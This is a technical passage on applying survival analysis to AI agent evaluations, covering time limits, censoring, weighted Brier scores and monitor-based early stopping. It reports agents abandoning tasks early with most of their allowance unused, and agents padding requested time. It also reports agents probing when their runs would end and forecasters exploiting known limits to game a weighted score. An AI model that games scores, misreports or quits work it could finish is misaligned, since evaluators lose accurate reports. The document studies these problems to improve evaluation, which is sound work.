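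Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to data of this kind. They ran 84,540 episodes of a task based on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a reward of one, which ended the episode, or keep waiting for a reward of two. Claiming counted as failure, so longer survival was the better outcome. Overall, 17.6% of agents claimed early, and they treated the other 82.4% as right-censored at step 20.

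No episode was cut off before step 20, so the Kaplan–Meier curve equals the share of agents still waiting at each step. It drops to 0.938 at the first step, when 6.2% of agents claimed, and ends at 0.824.

Survival analysis was still useful for studying when agents claimed. Some models failed mostly at the start, while others had a second wave of failures late in the episode, which can't be seen from the total at step 20. In a regression for the chance of claiming at each step, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for agents told to act as an adult.

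The curve contains no information about a 21st step, because this experiment didn't have one: agents that waited long enough received their reward. The instructions also told agents how long they had to wait, so a 40-step version might have produced a different curve from the first step.

For agent runs, the time after the limit usually matters. If all 1,000 runs in the earlier example had a five-hour limit, the evaluator would see 300 correct answers, 200 wrong ones and 500 cut-offs. The success rate within five hours would be exactly 0.30, but the rate within 10 hours could be anything from 0.30 to 0.80. In the original example it was 0.50, because 200 of the unfinished runs would have succeeded at hour 8. The records would be the same for an agent whose unfinished runs would all have failed.

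A model can estimate success beyond the time limit only by assuming what would happen after it. The 1,000 runs lasted 4,200 hours in total, so if correct and wrong answers occur at constant rates, the estimated success rate within 10 hours is 0.42. This estimate is the same for both agents, although their true rates are 0.50 and 0.30. Even a million runs with the same limit would not distinguish the two agents.

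The evaluator can still reject some forecasts. An average forecast of 0.9 for success within 10 hours must be too high, whatever would have happened after hour 5. Average forecasts of 0.4 and 0.7 are both compatible with the data.

### When the task determines the limit

Evaluators often give larger tasks larger limits. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated business tasks such as reconciling invoices and scheduling repairs. For each task, a rule-based program first produced a correct solution. The agent was allowed as many tool calls as the program had made, plus half the number of those calls that carried out business operations. Anyone who knows the task can therefore calculate the limit.

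When limits are set in advance, the probability of still observing an unfinished run of a given task is 1 up to its limit and 0 afterwards. Censoring weights require this probability to be positive, so their positivity assumption fails at any horizon past the limit. Kvamme and Borgan (2019) show in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* that the weighted Brier score can then reward bad forecasts.

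The ordinary Brier score rewards honesty. If a run has a true probability q of completing by the horizon and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p = q. With missing outcomes, the weighted score divides the squared error of each run whose status at the horizon is known by G, the probability of observing that run. If G is right and never zero, the expected score doesn't change.

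Suppose, however, that a run's limit C is shorter than the horizon. The evaluator learns its status at the horizon only if it completes before C. If the probability of that is q_C, the run's expected contribution to the score is

q_C(1 − p)²

This is smallest when p = 1, whatever the true probability, so the forecaster's best strategy is to declare every run with a short limit certain to complete. Kvamme and Borgan use the probability that the event has not happened yet, so in their version the best forecast matches the true probability up to the limit and then falls to zero.

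They account for only one kind of ending. If wrong answers can also end a run, the best forecast is the share of correct answers among runs that end before the limit, which is the same misleading figure an evaluator gets by dropping the cut-off runs.

Evaluators usually estimate G from all runs together, which avoids probabilities of zero. But a forecaster who knows the limits can still exploit the score. Suppose that, without limits, 30% of 1,000 runs would complete at hour 3, another 20% at hour 8, and the rest would still be going at hour 10. A random half of the runs have a five-hour limit, and the others have a 12-hour limit. Completions at hour 3 have a weight of 1, and runs observed past hour 5 have a weight of 2. An honest forecaster gives every run the true 10-hour probability of 0.5, while a forecaster exploiting the score gives 1 to runs with the short limit and 0.41 to the others.

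| Brier score (lower is better) | Honest forecaster | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| If every outcome were known | 0.250 | 0.379 |
| Weighted, with G from all runs | 0.250 | 0.206 |
| Only runs with a 12-hour limit | 0.250 | 0.258 |

The opportunist's forecasts are much worse, but their weighted score is better. Among runs with the short limit, only completions have a known status at hour 10, so a forecast of 1 is never penalised. Among the other runs, most of those with a weight of 2 are unfinished, which favours a forecast below 0.5.

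A forecaster can do this without intending to cheat. Kvamme and Borgan simulated 10,000 cases in which the event had the same small chance of happening at each of 1,000 time points, and they spread the limits evenly over the whole period. They then trained two neural networks to predict whether the event would have happened by each time, dropping cases whose limit had already cut them off. One network also received a number that revealed each case's limit.

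The correct prediction was the same for every case. The network that wasn't given the limits predicted too many events throughout. The network given the limits was fairly accurate up to each case's limit, then predicted that the event was certain to have happened. On test data with no missing outcomes, the true probabilities scored better than either network. On censored test data with weights from a Kaplan–Meier curve, the network given the limits scored better than the true probabilities.

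That simulation was deliberately a worst case. In a more realistic simulation, the limits depended on the cases' characteristics in a way too complicated for the network to learn, and the usual weighted scores ranked the methods correctly. When Kvamme and Borgan made the limits easy to learn, a network trained without the cut-off cases again got better weighted scores than one that handled those cases properly, although its predictions were worse.

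Kvamme and Borgan first noticed the problem when predicting when customers of KKBox, a music streaming service, would cancel. The data ended on 29 January 2017, so each customer's limit depended on when they had joined. With Kaplan–Meier weights, a network trained without the cut-off customers scored better at long horizons than one trained with a proper survival method. Estimating the weights from customers' characteristics mostly reversed the order, but the result depended heavily on the maximum weight allowed. Nobody knows when the cut-off customers cancelled, so the data don't show which ranking is right, though the simulations give reason to doubt the first.

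Kvamme and Borgan expect the problem mainly with flexible machine-learning methods, since a simple statistical model is unlikely to predict the limits precisely enough to benefit. Agent evaluations may be more susceptible to it, because the forecaster often doesn't have to infer the limit. In SkillHorizon, for example, the agent's instructions include its tool allowance, so an agent asked to predict its own success would already know the limit.

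### Scoring only runs with a long enough limit

Kvamme and Borgan's solution is to score a run only if its limit reaches the horizon, whether or not it finished early. They call the result the administrative Brier score:

sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ)² over runs with Cᵢ ≥ h, divided by the number of such runs

As before, yᵢ is the outcome of run i and pᵢ is its forecast. No outcome in this group is missing, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate any weights. In the table above, this score correctly ranks the honest forecaster higher. The same selection of runs works for an ordinary calibration curve.

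In the eight-run example with a horizon of 10 hours, runs 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 had limits of 12 hours. Two of those five succeeded, so the estimate is 2/5, or 0.40. The evaluator has to leave out run 1, even though it succeeded after an hour, because its limit was only four hours. If the run had needed six hours, its outcome would be unknown.

Selecting runs by their limit uses only a decision that the evaluator made before each run started. Dropping the cut-off runs instead makes a run's inclusion depend on how it went, and it keeps run 1, which gives the earlier figure of 0.50. Selecting by limit requires a record of the limit for every run, including those that never reached it.

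The disadvantage is that the evaluator discards information. The Aalen–Johansen estimate of 0.465 uses run 1's success and the hours that runs 2 and 5 lasted, while the 0.40 estimate leaves out these three runs and uses only five. If limits are unrelated to the task and the forecast, leaving them out makes the estimate less precise for no benefit.

When limits differ by task, a calibration curve for a given horizon covers only the tasks whose limits are at least that long. If easy tasks have a limit of two hours and hard tasks have a limit of 20, a curve for a 10-hour horizon covers only hard tasks, and a curve for a two-hour horizon covers both. A forecaster who is overconfident on hard tasks could then look well calibrated at two hours and overconfident at 10, even if the errors on hard tasks were equally large at both horizons. To compare horizons fairly, the evaluator should use the same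 tasks for both curves.

No method can fully recover what would have happened after the time limit, but this matters little when few runs are cut off. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks with a two-hour limit and gives 90 correct answers and six wrong ones, with four runs cut off. Its success rate within 10 hours must lie between 0.90 and 0.94, which is precise enough for most purposes. If 60 of the 100 runs had been cut off, the evaluator would need to run those tasks for longer.

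The administrative score also doesn't assess forecasts for the runs it leaves out. In Kvamme and Borgan's first simulation, the network that was given the limits scored almost as well as the true probabilities, because its absurd predictions were all for cases beyond their limits. An evaluator can check for this problem by getting forecasts at several horizons for each task. A completion probability that jumps towards 1 just after the task's limit is a warning sign.

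### When the agent knows its limit

So far, we have treated T as a fixed property of a run, with the limit determining only whether the evaluator sees it. This is reasonable for a patient in a study that closes in December, because the closing date has no effect on the disease. But if an agent knows the limit, its completion time can depend on it. An agent that knows it has five hours may submit a rough answer in the fourth hour, when it might have kept working if given 12.

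Setting the limits at random does not solve this. Suppose 500 agents know they have 12 hours. Of these, 150 succeed at hour 3, 100 succeed at hour 8, and the rest are still working at hour 10. Another 500 agents know they have five hours, so they rush. At hour 4 they submit 200 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, and the evaluator cuts off the other 100 runs at hour 5. The Aalen–Johansen estimate of success within 10 hours for all 1,000 runs is 0.48, which is wrong for both groups. The success rate is 0.50 for agents with 12 hours, and 0.40 for agents with five hours by the time their limit is reached. Using only the runs with 12-hour limits gives the correct estimate of 0.50 for that group.

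When the limits are known, the evaluator can partly check whether agents ignored them by comparing the two groups over the first five hours, when both can be observed. If agents ignored their limits, the groups should have similar results. Here, 40% of agents with the short limit have succeeded by hour 5, compared with 30% of the others, and only the agents with the short limit have submitted wrong answers. If limits differ by task, the evaluator has to run the same task under more than one limit for this comparison.

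*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports an experiment close to this. It used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed the usual time limits, and instructed agents to work for the full length of a specified period. Each agent attempted each task three times, each with a different period, typically 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes for short tasks and up to 60 hours for the longest. A run would be stopped only if it reached twice the longest period requested for that task. The agents were not told about this cutoff, and 41 of about 2,000 runs reached it.

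| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

When a GPT-6 Astra run ends therefore depends mostly on how long it is asked to run. Its runs typically missed a requested time by a factor of only 1.18, while its predictions of its own running time without a request were typically off by a factor of 2.9. Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, except on open-ended work such as optimisation, where it also ran much longer when asked to.

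Each agent scored the same with the longest period as with the shortest on nearly two-thirds of tasks, and higher on only about a quarter. Agents sometimes just filled the extra time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify the transcripts of 158 Astra runs. In 14 of them the agent slept after apparently finishing, and in 74 it went back over earlier work, though some of that checking may have been useful. On one science question with a requested time of 75 seconds, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds and then kept checking the clock until the time had passed. An evaluator with a 60-second horizon who goes by the time of submission would count that run as a failure, even if the answer was correct.

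There was some evidence of the opposite problem. On one computer-use task, Fable stopped with a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for an hour. But each agent attempted each task only once per requested period, so chance could explain this difference. Agents were asked to fill the time, and they could respond differently to a warning that the run will be stopped at a certain time.

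The agents in SkillHorizon were told their hard limit, but most of those that failed never reached it. Five models attempted 1,050 tasks each, and only 169 of the 5,250 runs failed by using up their tool allowance. Among runs that ended with an unsuccessful final answer, Liu and colleagues counted those that had met less than a quarter of the task's goals with more than half the allowance unused. The share rose from 2.4% for the smallest tasks to 54.0% (381 of 706 runs) for the largest. In one of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its answer after completing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. When the system prompted it to confirm that the task should end, it submitted its answer again.

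These runs ended on their own, so they count as wrong endings, not cut-offs. A larger allowance would probably not have helped most of them. But the experiment doesn't show that knowing the limit made the agents stop, because Liu and colleagues did not vary the allowance for a given task or hide it from some agents.

The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, seems to matter a great deal. On 50 of the finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18% of the time in the main harness and 84% in OpenAI's Codex, with the same tool allowances. Unsuccessful final answers fell from 38 to 8. The cause is unclear because several things changed, including how the model called its tools and how the harness shortened its history. Whatever the cause, a forecaster trained on runs in one harness could be badly wrong about the same model in another.

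### Shortening the records afterwards

If every run has the same generous time limit, an evaluator can estimate the success rate at any earlier time by counting the runs that had succeeded by then. If agents adapt to the time they have, this is a different quantity from the success rate they would have had under a shorter limit.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) are careful about this distinction in *CheckerBench*. They gave agents 300 tasks that involved writing a checker, a program that scans code for a particular kind of security flaw. They tested 21 combinations of model and harness, three times each, with a 50-minute limit. Afterwards, they calculated how many runs had finished successfully by earlier times.

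| Minutes | Runs finished successfully |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.24% |
| 30 | 26.05% |
| 50 | 32.30% |

A forecast that agents with a 50-minute limit would succeed within 10 minutes could be checked against the 7.24%. But He and colleagues did not run any agents with a 10-minute limit, and they point out that these results are "not separately rerun deadline experiments". They also counted only final submissions, so an agent that had a working checker after nine minutes and tested it for another 20 counts as unfinished at 10 minutes. With a 10-minute limit, it might have submitted the checker straight away.

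The table can't be extended past 50 minutes either. Running out of time was the largest category among the 4,360 failures that He and colleagues analysed, at 25.32%, and nobody knows how many of those runs were close to a working checker. The small gain in the last 10 minutes, 2.25 percentage points, therefore doesn't show that more time would achieve little.

Liu and colleagues also shortened the records of runs after they had finished. They took 3,374 runs in which the agent had failed at least one check within the number of tool calls that the rule-based program had needed. For the largest tasks, 5.3% of these runs had succeeded within that number of calls, and 27.4% within the full allowance. The agents had planned for the full allowance, so the 5.3% may be lower than the success rate of agents that knew they had fewer calls.

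A forecast should therefore specify both the horizon and what the agent knows about its limit. To measure how long an agent takes when it is under no time pressure, the evaluator can enforce a limit without revealing it. This may not always work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents, believed to come from internal OpenAI runs, that tried to find out when their runs would end. If agents will have deadlines in actual use, the evaluator can set the limit at the horizon and tell the agent what it is.

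## What if runs are stopped because of how the agent is doing?

Many runs stop for reasons that depend on how the agent is doing, unlike a limit that the evaluator sets in advance. This progress-dependent stopping makes runs that are going badly, or well, more likely to end early. It violates independent censoring, because the runs that continue no longer represent the ones that the evaluator stopped.

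### How progress affects stopping

In the simplest case, someone reads the logs and ends the runs that seem stuck. Software can do the same. *Agent Stuck Detector* describes a rule in OpenHands, which is software for building agents. The rule can halt a run if, for example, the agent gets the same result from the same action four times or the same error three times. The rule is on by default, so an evaluator may be using it without having chosen to.

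Other systems stop a run when a model predicts that it will fail. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to predict failure from the task description and the agent's last eight steps. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicted failure from the internal activations of the agent's own model, starting in the first round of interaction. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs, then showed the same agent the record up to each turn and asked whether it could still finish the task. Stopping runs when the answer was "impossible" would save 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

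Promising runs can be stopped too. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a training system ended an attempt once its predicted probability of success was high or low enough, and recorded the predicted outcome as the result. This saves compute in training, but an evaluator can't use these records to check calibration, because that would only compare predictions with other predictions.

Some stops are accidental, but a confused agent may be more likely to cause one by producing malformed output that crashes the software. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, errors caused by the agent or its code prevented a verdict in 21 attempts, or 1.2%. *HWRE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on hardware designs, excludes from its pass rates all runs that ended in a crash, a provider overload, a sandbox failure or a refusal by the provider's cyber-safety filter. An overload probably has little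 to do with the agent's progress, but a safety filter reacts to the run's content. As before, a crash that the agent caused counts as a competing outcome, not a cut-off.

Choosing a fixed limit with stuck agents in mind does not make the limit depend on progress. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the Inspect evaluation software, recommends limits on time, messages, turns, tokens or cost partly because a model can get stuck with no realistic prospect of finishing. A 10-hour limit stops every unfinished run at hour 10, whether or not the agent is stuck. A cost limit is more complicated if the forecast is in hours.

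### One hundred runs, half of them stuck

Suppose 100 runs are unfinished at hour 5. Fifty are on track, and 80% of them would succeed by hour 10. The other 50 are stuck, and 20% of them would succeed by then. The true success rate by hour 10 is therefore (40 + 10)/100, or 0.50.

At hour 5, the evaluator stops four in five of the stuck runs. That leaves 50 on-track runs, of which 40 succeed, and 10 stuck runs, of which two succeed.

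| Method | Calculation | Estimated success by 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the stopped runs | 42/60 | 0.70 |
| Assume independent censoring | (42 + 40 × 0.70)/100 | 0.70 |
| Count the stopped runs as failures | 42/100 | 0.42 |

The Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen estimators, ordinary pseudo-values and weights that ignore progress all give the figure in the second row, because they treat stopped runs as if they would have succeeded at the same rate as the runs that continued. If a forecaster correctly gave every run a 0.5 probability of success, those forecasts would look 20 percentage points too low compared with that figure. They would look 8 points too high if the evaluator counted the stopped runs as failures.

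If the evaluator had instead stopped four in five of the runs that were on track, only 18 of the remaining 60 would succeed, and the estimate from the first two methods would be 0.30.

Errors of this size can occur with real agents. Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using runs whose final results they knew, so they could tell which of the stopped runs would have succeeded. They used two settings, one meant to stop about 5% of successful runs and the other about 25%. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

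| Agent | Setting | Runs stopped | Share of stopped runs that would have succeeded | True success rate | Success rate, stopped runs dropped | Success rate, stopped runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5% | 13.4% | 23.9% | 67% | 73% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 38.8% | 41.2% | 67% | 83% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 31.2% | 53.2% | 67% | 74% | 51% |

The monitor was less accurate for Gemini 3 Flash, so its stops were closer to random and dropping the stopped runs caused less error. A monitor that is better at finding failures makes this error larger.

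Trying the task again does not show how the stopped run would have ended. Wang and colleagues restarted the stopped Qwen3.6-27B runs from scratch at the 25% setting. Of the runs that would have succeeded, 27.5% failed on the new attempt, while 20.2% of those that would have failed succeeded. These changes almost cancelled out, leaving the overall success rate at 66.8% instead of 66.6%. For two other agents, restarting raised the success rate by 1.6 and 1.4 points. For estimating the success rate, new attempts would therefore have been much better than having no results for the stopped runs. But stopping and restarting used 18.2% more tokens than letting every Qwen3.6-27B run finish, so an evaluator who wanted only the success rate would have done better to let the runs finish.

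### When the limit is in dollars and the forecast is in hours

Agents that are failing often use more tokens. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compared ways of connecting models to tools, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run 81,510. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which gives coding agents a series of related requests, found that failing attempts produced more output tokens than passing ones in the same round. The cause is unclear, since a difficult situation might lead to both failure and higher token use. Either way, a token or cost limit allows a failing agent fewer rounds.

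Suppose the on-track agents in the example spend $10 an hour and the stuck ones $20, and the evaluator stops every run at $100 instead of choosing which runs to stop. On-track agents can then run for 10 hours, but all 50 stuck runs stop after five. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of success within 10 hours is 0.80. For a forecast of success within $100, no outcome is missing, and the observed rate of 0.40 is correct.

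Medical researchers have the reverse problem when they want to analyse costs but a study limits follow-up time. Chen, Bang and Hoch (2024), in *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, explain that healthier patients accumulate costs more slowly, so they have cost less both when follow-up ends and by the time they die. The same happens with an agent that spends r dollars an hour. If it would complete the task at hour T but the evaluator stops it at hour C, it would have cost r × T at completion and has cost r × C when stopped. These costs are related even if T and C are independent, because both depend on r.

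Suppose the evaluator wants to check a forecast of success within $100, and stops a random half of the same 100 runs at hour 6 and the rest at hour 12. The 40 on-track runs that can succeed would do so at hour 8, after spending $80. The stuck runs reach $100 at hour 5 without finishing, so the true success rate within $100 is 0.40.

Half of the on-track runs stop at hour 6, when they have spent $60, so the evaluator sees only 20 of the successes. At $80, 75 runs are still under observation: the other 25 on-track runs and all 50 stuck ones. The Kaplan–Meier estimate on the dollar scale is therefore 20/75, or 0.27.

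Chen, Bang and Hoch recommend weights based on time because the cut-offs are independent on that scale. Here, a run's outcome is known once it has succeeded or spent $100. The stuck runs reach that point before any cut-offs, so each has a weight of 1. The 25 on-track runs that continue past hour 6 each have a weight of 2, so the estimate is (2 × 20)/100, or 0.40.

They also describe a way to estimate average costs that uses the records of patients who leave the study early. The method divides each record into years and estimates each year's cost separately, so a patient who leaves after three years still contributes to the estimates for those three. An evaluator could do the same with hourly records of an agent's spending.

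Time-based weights do not solve the original problem, where the limit is in dollars and the forecast is in hours. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times* assumes that the time when researchers stop recording a patient's costs is independent of the patient's cost history, given the treatment and other recorded characteristics. A dollar limit breaks this assumption because it stops a run when its costs reach a certain level. The simplest solution is to state the forecast in the same unit as the limit.

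### Weights based on a run's history

If the log shows which runs were stuck at hour 5, the evaluator can correct the estimate in the original example. Each on-track run had a probability of 1 of continuing, so its weight is 1. Each stuck run had a probability of 0.2, so the 10 that continued have a weight of 5. The estimated success rate is

(40 × 1 + 2 × 5)/100 = 0.50

which is correct. The disadvantage is that the estimate now depends heavily on 10 runs. If three of them had succeeded instead of two, it would have been 0.55. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

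(sum of wᵢ)²/(sum of wᵢ²) = 100²/(50 × 1² + 10 × 5²) = 33

By this measure, the evaluator's 60 outcomes are only about as informative as 33 equally weighted ones. The formula is a rough guide because it ignores what the outcomes were. In this example, a calculation from the true probabilities shows that the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 38 runs that all reached the horizon.

An evaluator may decide several times during a run whether to stop it. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the evaluator stops run i at time tⱼ, given everything recorded about the run up to then. The probability that the run escapes being stopped before time t is

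Gᵢ(t) = product of (1 − pᵢⱼ) over all decision times tⱼ < t

and the weight is 1/Gᵢ, as before. For example, suppose the evaluator stops 80% of stuck runs at hour 5 and 50% of stuck runs at hour 7. A run that is stuck both times but continues has G = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and a weight of 10. A run that gets stuck only after hour 5 has a weight of 2.

An evaluator who designed the stopping rule may know these probabilities exactly, as Lotan and colleagues do. Otherwise, the evaluator has to estimate them with a model that predicts stopping from the run's history. Loe, Murray and Wu (2025) do something similar in *A Random Forest Inverse Probability Weighted Pseudo-Observation Framework for Alternating Recurrent Events*, where they estimate how soon people caring for patients with brain injuries become depressed. Carers who are already depressed can't contribute to that estimate. The researchers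 use variables such as the time since the last episode and the number of earlier episodes to predict who is missing, and then use those predictions to weight the pseudo-values of the other carers. For an agent, useful variables might include the number of repeated errors, the time since a test last passed and the rate of spending.

The calibmsm package by Pate and colleagues does not calculate weights of this kind, so an evaluator who uses it has to supply them.

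History-based weights need a weaker assumption than independent censoring. Statisticians call it coarsening at random, and Sandqvist (2026), in *A doubly robust learner for regression and inference with right-censored outcomes*, states it as

r(c | x) = r̃(c, xᶜ)

Here r(c | x) is the probability density of being cut off at time c for a run whose full course would be x, and xᶜ is the part of that course up to c. Under the equation, the chance of being stopped at a given time can depend on anything recorded by then, but not on what would have happened afterwards. For example, if two runs have identical records at hour 5, the evaluator must be equally likely to stop either one, even if only one would have succeeded. Sandqvist's example is a clinical trial in which patients are more likely to drop out as their recorded health gets worse.

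Raghu and colleagues make a similar assumption alongside the stricter one that rules out monitors. They assume that once the record up to the stopping point is known, knowing that the run stopped there doesn't help predict its eventual outcome. A monitor can satisfy this condition if it uses only recorded information. Wang and colleagues' monitor reads text that an ordinary log would contain, but Ruan and colleagues' monitor uses internal activations, so an evaluator would have to save its scores as well. If a person stopped runs for unrecorded reasons, weights based on the recorded history can't fully correct the bias.

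### Why starting information is not enough

All 100 runs in the example could be attempts by one agent at one task, with the same forecast. Grouping the runs by agent, task or forecast before calculating pseudo-values would then put them all in one group, and the average would still be 0.70. Grouping works only if the stops are random within each group, and here they depend on something that happened after the runs started.

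The evaluator could instead group the runs by whether they were stuck at hour 5. The average pseudo-value would be 0.80 in one group and 0.20 in the other, which gives the correct overall rate of 0.50. This works because every run reached hour 5 and the evaluator stopped runs only then. If the evaluator also stopped runs at hour 7, they would need to know which runs were stuck then, but the runs stopped at hour 5 never got that far.

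Alternatively, "on track" and "stuck" can be separate states in the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which can follow runs as they move between states. It then estimates the success rate from each state using only runs in that state, and combines the two rates: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. Because the estimator allows for runs changing state, repeated stops are not a problem in themselves.

This version assumes that a run's prospects depend only on its current state and the time. If a run that has been stuck for three hours is less likely to succeed than one that just got stuck, the estimate can be biased. Sandqvist tested a related estimator on simulated data that broke this assumption and found a clear bias, but only when the violation was strong and dropping out depended heavily on the state. For moderate violations, the simpler method may be good enough.

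### Doubly robust pseudo-outcomes

A weighted estimate is wrong if the stopping probabilities are wrong. The evaluator could instead predict how each stopped run would have ended, but then the estimate depends on those predictions being right. Sandqvist's doubly robust pseudo-outcomes combine the two approaches and are correct on average if either the stopping probabilities or the predictions are right.

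Let m be a run's continuation probability when the evaluator decides whether to stop it, meaning the probability that it would succeed by the horizon if continued. Let G be the probability that the evaluator lets it continue, and Y its outcome, coded as 1 for success and 0 for failure. With a single decision time, Sandqvist's formula simplifies to

pseudo-outcome = m if the evaluator stops the run

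pseudo-outcome = m + (Y − m)/G if the run continues

With several decision times, the formula applies a correction at each one. A stopped run is assigned its predicted outcome. A run that continues is assigned its prediction plus a weighted correction for the prediction's error, because the predictions for stopped runs would have similar errors.

In the example, the on-track runs have G = 1, so their pseudo-outcomes are simply 1 or 0. The stuck runs have m = 0.2 and G = 0.2:

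- The 40 stopped runs each get 0.2.
- The two that continue and succeed each get 0.2 + 0.8/0.2 = 4.2.
- The eight that continue and fail each get 0.2 − 0.2/0.2 = −0.8.

These add up to 10, the number of stuck runs that would have succeeded. Together with the 40 successes among the on-track runs, they give 0.50.

Suppose the evaluator gets one or both models wrong by ignoring progress. The wrong stopping model gives every run a 0.6 probability of continuing, and the wrong prediction model gives every run a continuation probability of 0.5.

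| Stopping probabilities | Predictions | Weights alone | Predictions alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

When both models are wrong, the doubly robust method does not protect against bias, and in this case it does worse than the predictions alone. Small errors matter less because the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If both models were half as wrong, the doubly robust estimate would be 0.56 instead of 0.70.

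Ordinary pseudo-values are closely related to this method. Sandqvist points out that the infinitesimal jackknife gives the same values as the doubly robust formula when censoring is completely random. In the example, this means using G = 0.6 and m = 0.70 for every run, and the average is again 0.70. In the doubly robust version, both numbers can depend on the run's history.

To draw a calibration curve, the evaluator smooths the pseudo-outcomes against the forecasts, as with ordinary pseudo-values. Sandqvist recommends cross-fitting, in which the evaluator fits the two models on one part of the data, calculates the pseudo-outcomes in another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. This prevents a flexible model from being evaluated on the runs it was fitted to. The evaluator should keep all attempts at the same task in the same part. If the models are accurate enough, the evaluator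 can calculate standard confidence intervals for a local average as if the pseudo-outcomes were real outcomes.

The pseudo-outcomes vary more than real outcomes would, even if both models are exactly right. In the example, their variance is 0.57, compared with 0.25 for the true outcomes, so 100 of them give about as precise an estimate as 44 fully observed runs. That is slightly better than the 38 for weights alone, because the method also uses the records of the stopped runs.

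Sandqvist tested the method by estimating how long simulated people were ill, depending on one characteristic. These people could fall ill and die, and they dropped out of the study only while healthy. With a deliberately wrong model of dropping out, estimates from weights alone were poor and hardly improved when samples grew beyond 5,000 people. Doubly robust estimates with the same wrong model were about as accurate as those with a good model of dropping out. But the smallest samples had 1,000 people, and an evaluator with 100 runs would have much less data for fitting two models.

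### When every stuck run is stopped

All these corrections need some stuck runs to continue. Suppose the evaluator stops 49 of the 50 stuck runs. The remaining run then has a weight of 50, so the estimated success rate is 0.90 if that run succeeds and 0.40 if it fails. The effective sample size is about four.

If the evaluator stops all 50 stuck runs, positivity fails. No stuck run finishes, so there is none to weight, and the doubly robust formula would divide by zero. Weighted regression gives 40/50, or 0.80, while weighted outcomes give 40/100, or 0.40. The weights add up to 50 although there were 100 runs, which is a useful warning sign. From these data, we can conclude only that the true success rate is between 0.40 and 0.90.

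Automatic rules often cause this problem. A monitor that stops every run above a certain risk score can satisfy coarsening at random, because its decisions depend only on the recorded score. But since none of those runs continue, the data can't show how they would have ended. A dollar limit causes the same problem for runs that spend quickly.

For the stopped runs, the evaluator could use a success rate from earlier runs that nobody stopped, but that rate might not apply to a new agent. At the 25% setting, Wang and colleagues used the same monitor with a separate threshold for each agent. The share of stopped runs that would have succeeded was 24% for Qwen3.5-9B, 41% for Qwen3.6-27B and 53% for Gemini 3 Flash. Using the Qwen3.5-9B figure for the stopped Gemini runs would have underestimated Gemini's overall success rate by about 9 percentage points.

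Without such outside evidence, the evaluator can still check forecasts for the runs that were on track at hour 5, of which 80% succeeded. To check forecasts for all 100 runs, the evaluator would have to let some of the stuck runs continue, preferably a random sample.

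## What can be said when the reason for stopping was not recorded?

Suppose the log for the 100 runs shows only that 50 of them stopped at hour 5, and that 40 of the other 50 succeeded by hour 10. If someone stopped a random half, about 80% of the stopped runs would also have succeeded, so the true success rate is about 0.80. If someone stopped the stuck runs, only 20% of them would have succeeded, so the true rate is 0.50. The log is the same in both cases, so weights based on a run's history can't correct the estimate.

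More runs with the same kind of log would not help either, because the evaluator sees only the earlier of the completion time T and the cut-off time C in each run. In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) proved that any records of this kind fit a model in which T and C are independent, even if they are strongly dependent. He was writing about animals that can die from several causes, but the same problem arises here.

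His example, with times in hours, is

P(T > t, C > c) = exp(−0.1t − 0.2c − 0.02tc)

The last term makes slow runs likely to be cut off early. If nobody stopped any runs, 63% would complete within 10 hours. With unlimited runs, the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be 86%, because fast runs make up a growing share of those still under observation. A model with independent cut-offs would reproduce these records perfectly, but Tsiatis warns that such a match does not confirm that the cut-offs were independent.

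### Worst-case bounds

The evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates, as in the earlier examples:

(correct by h)/n ≤ success rate by h ≤ (correct by h + cut off before h)/n

In *Competing Risks*, Lindqvist (2006) credits bounds of this form to Peterson. The bounds were 3/8 and 5/8 for the eight runs, and 0.40 and 0.90 for the 100 runs. Both bounds count a wrong answer as a failure. The gap between them is the share of runs with an unknown outcome, so a larger sample with the same share of cut-offs doesn't narrow it.

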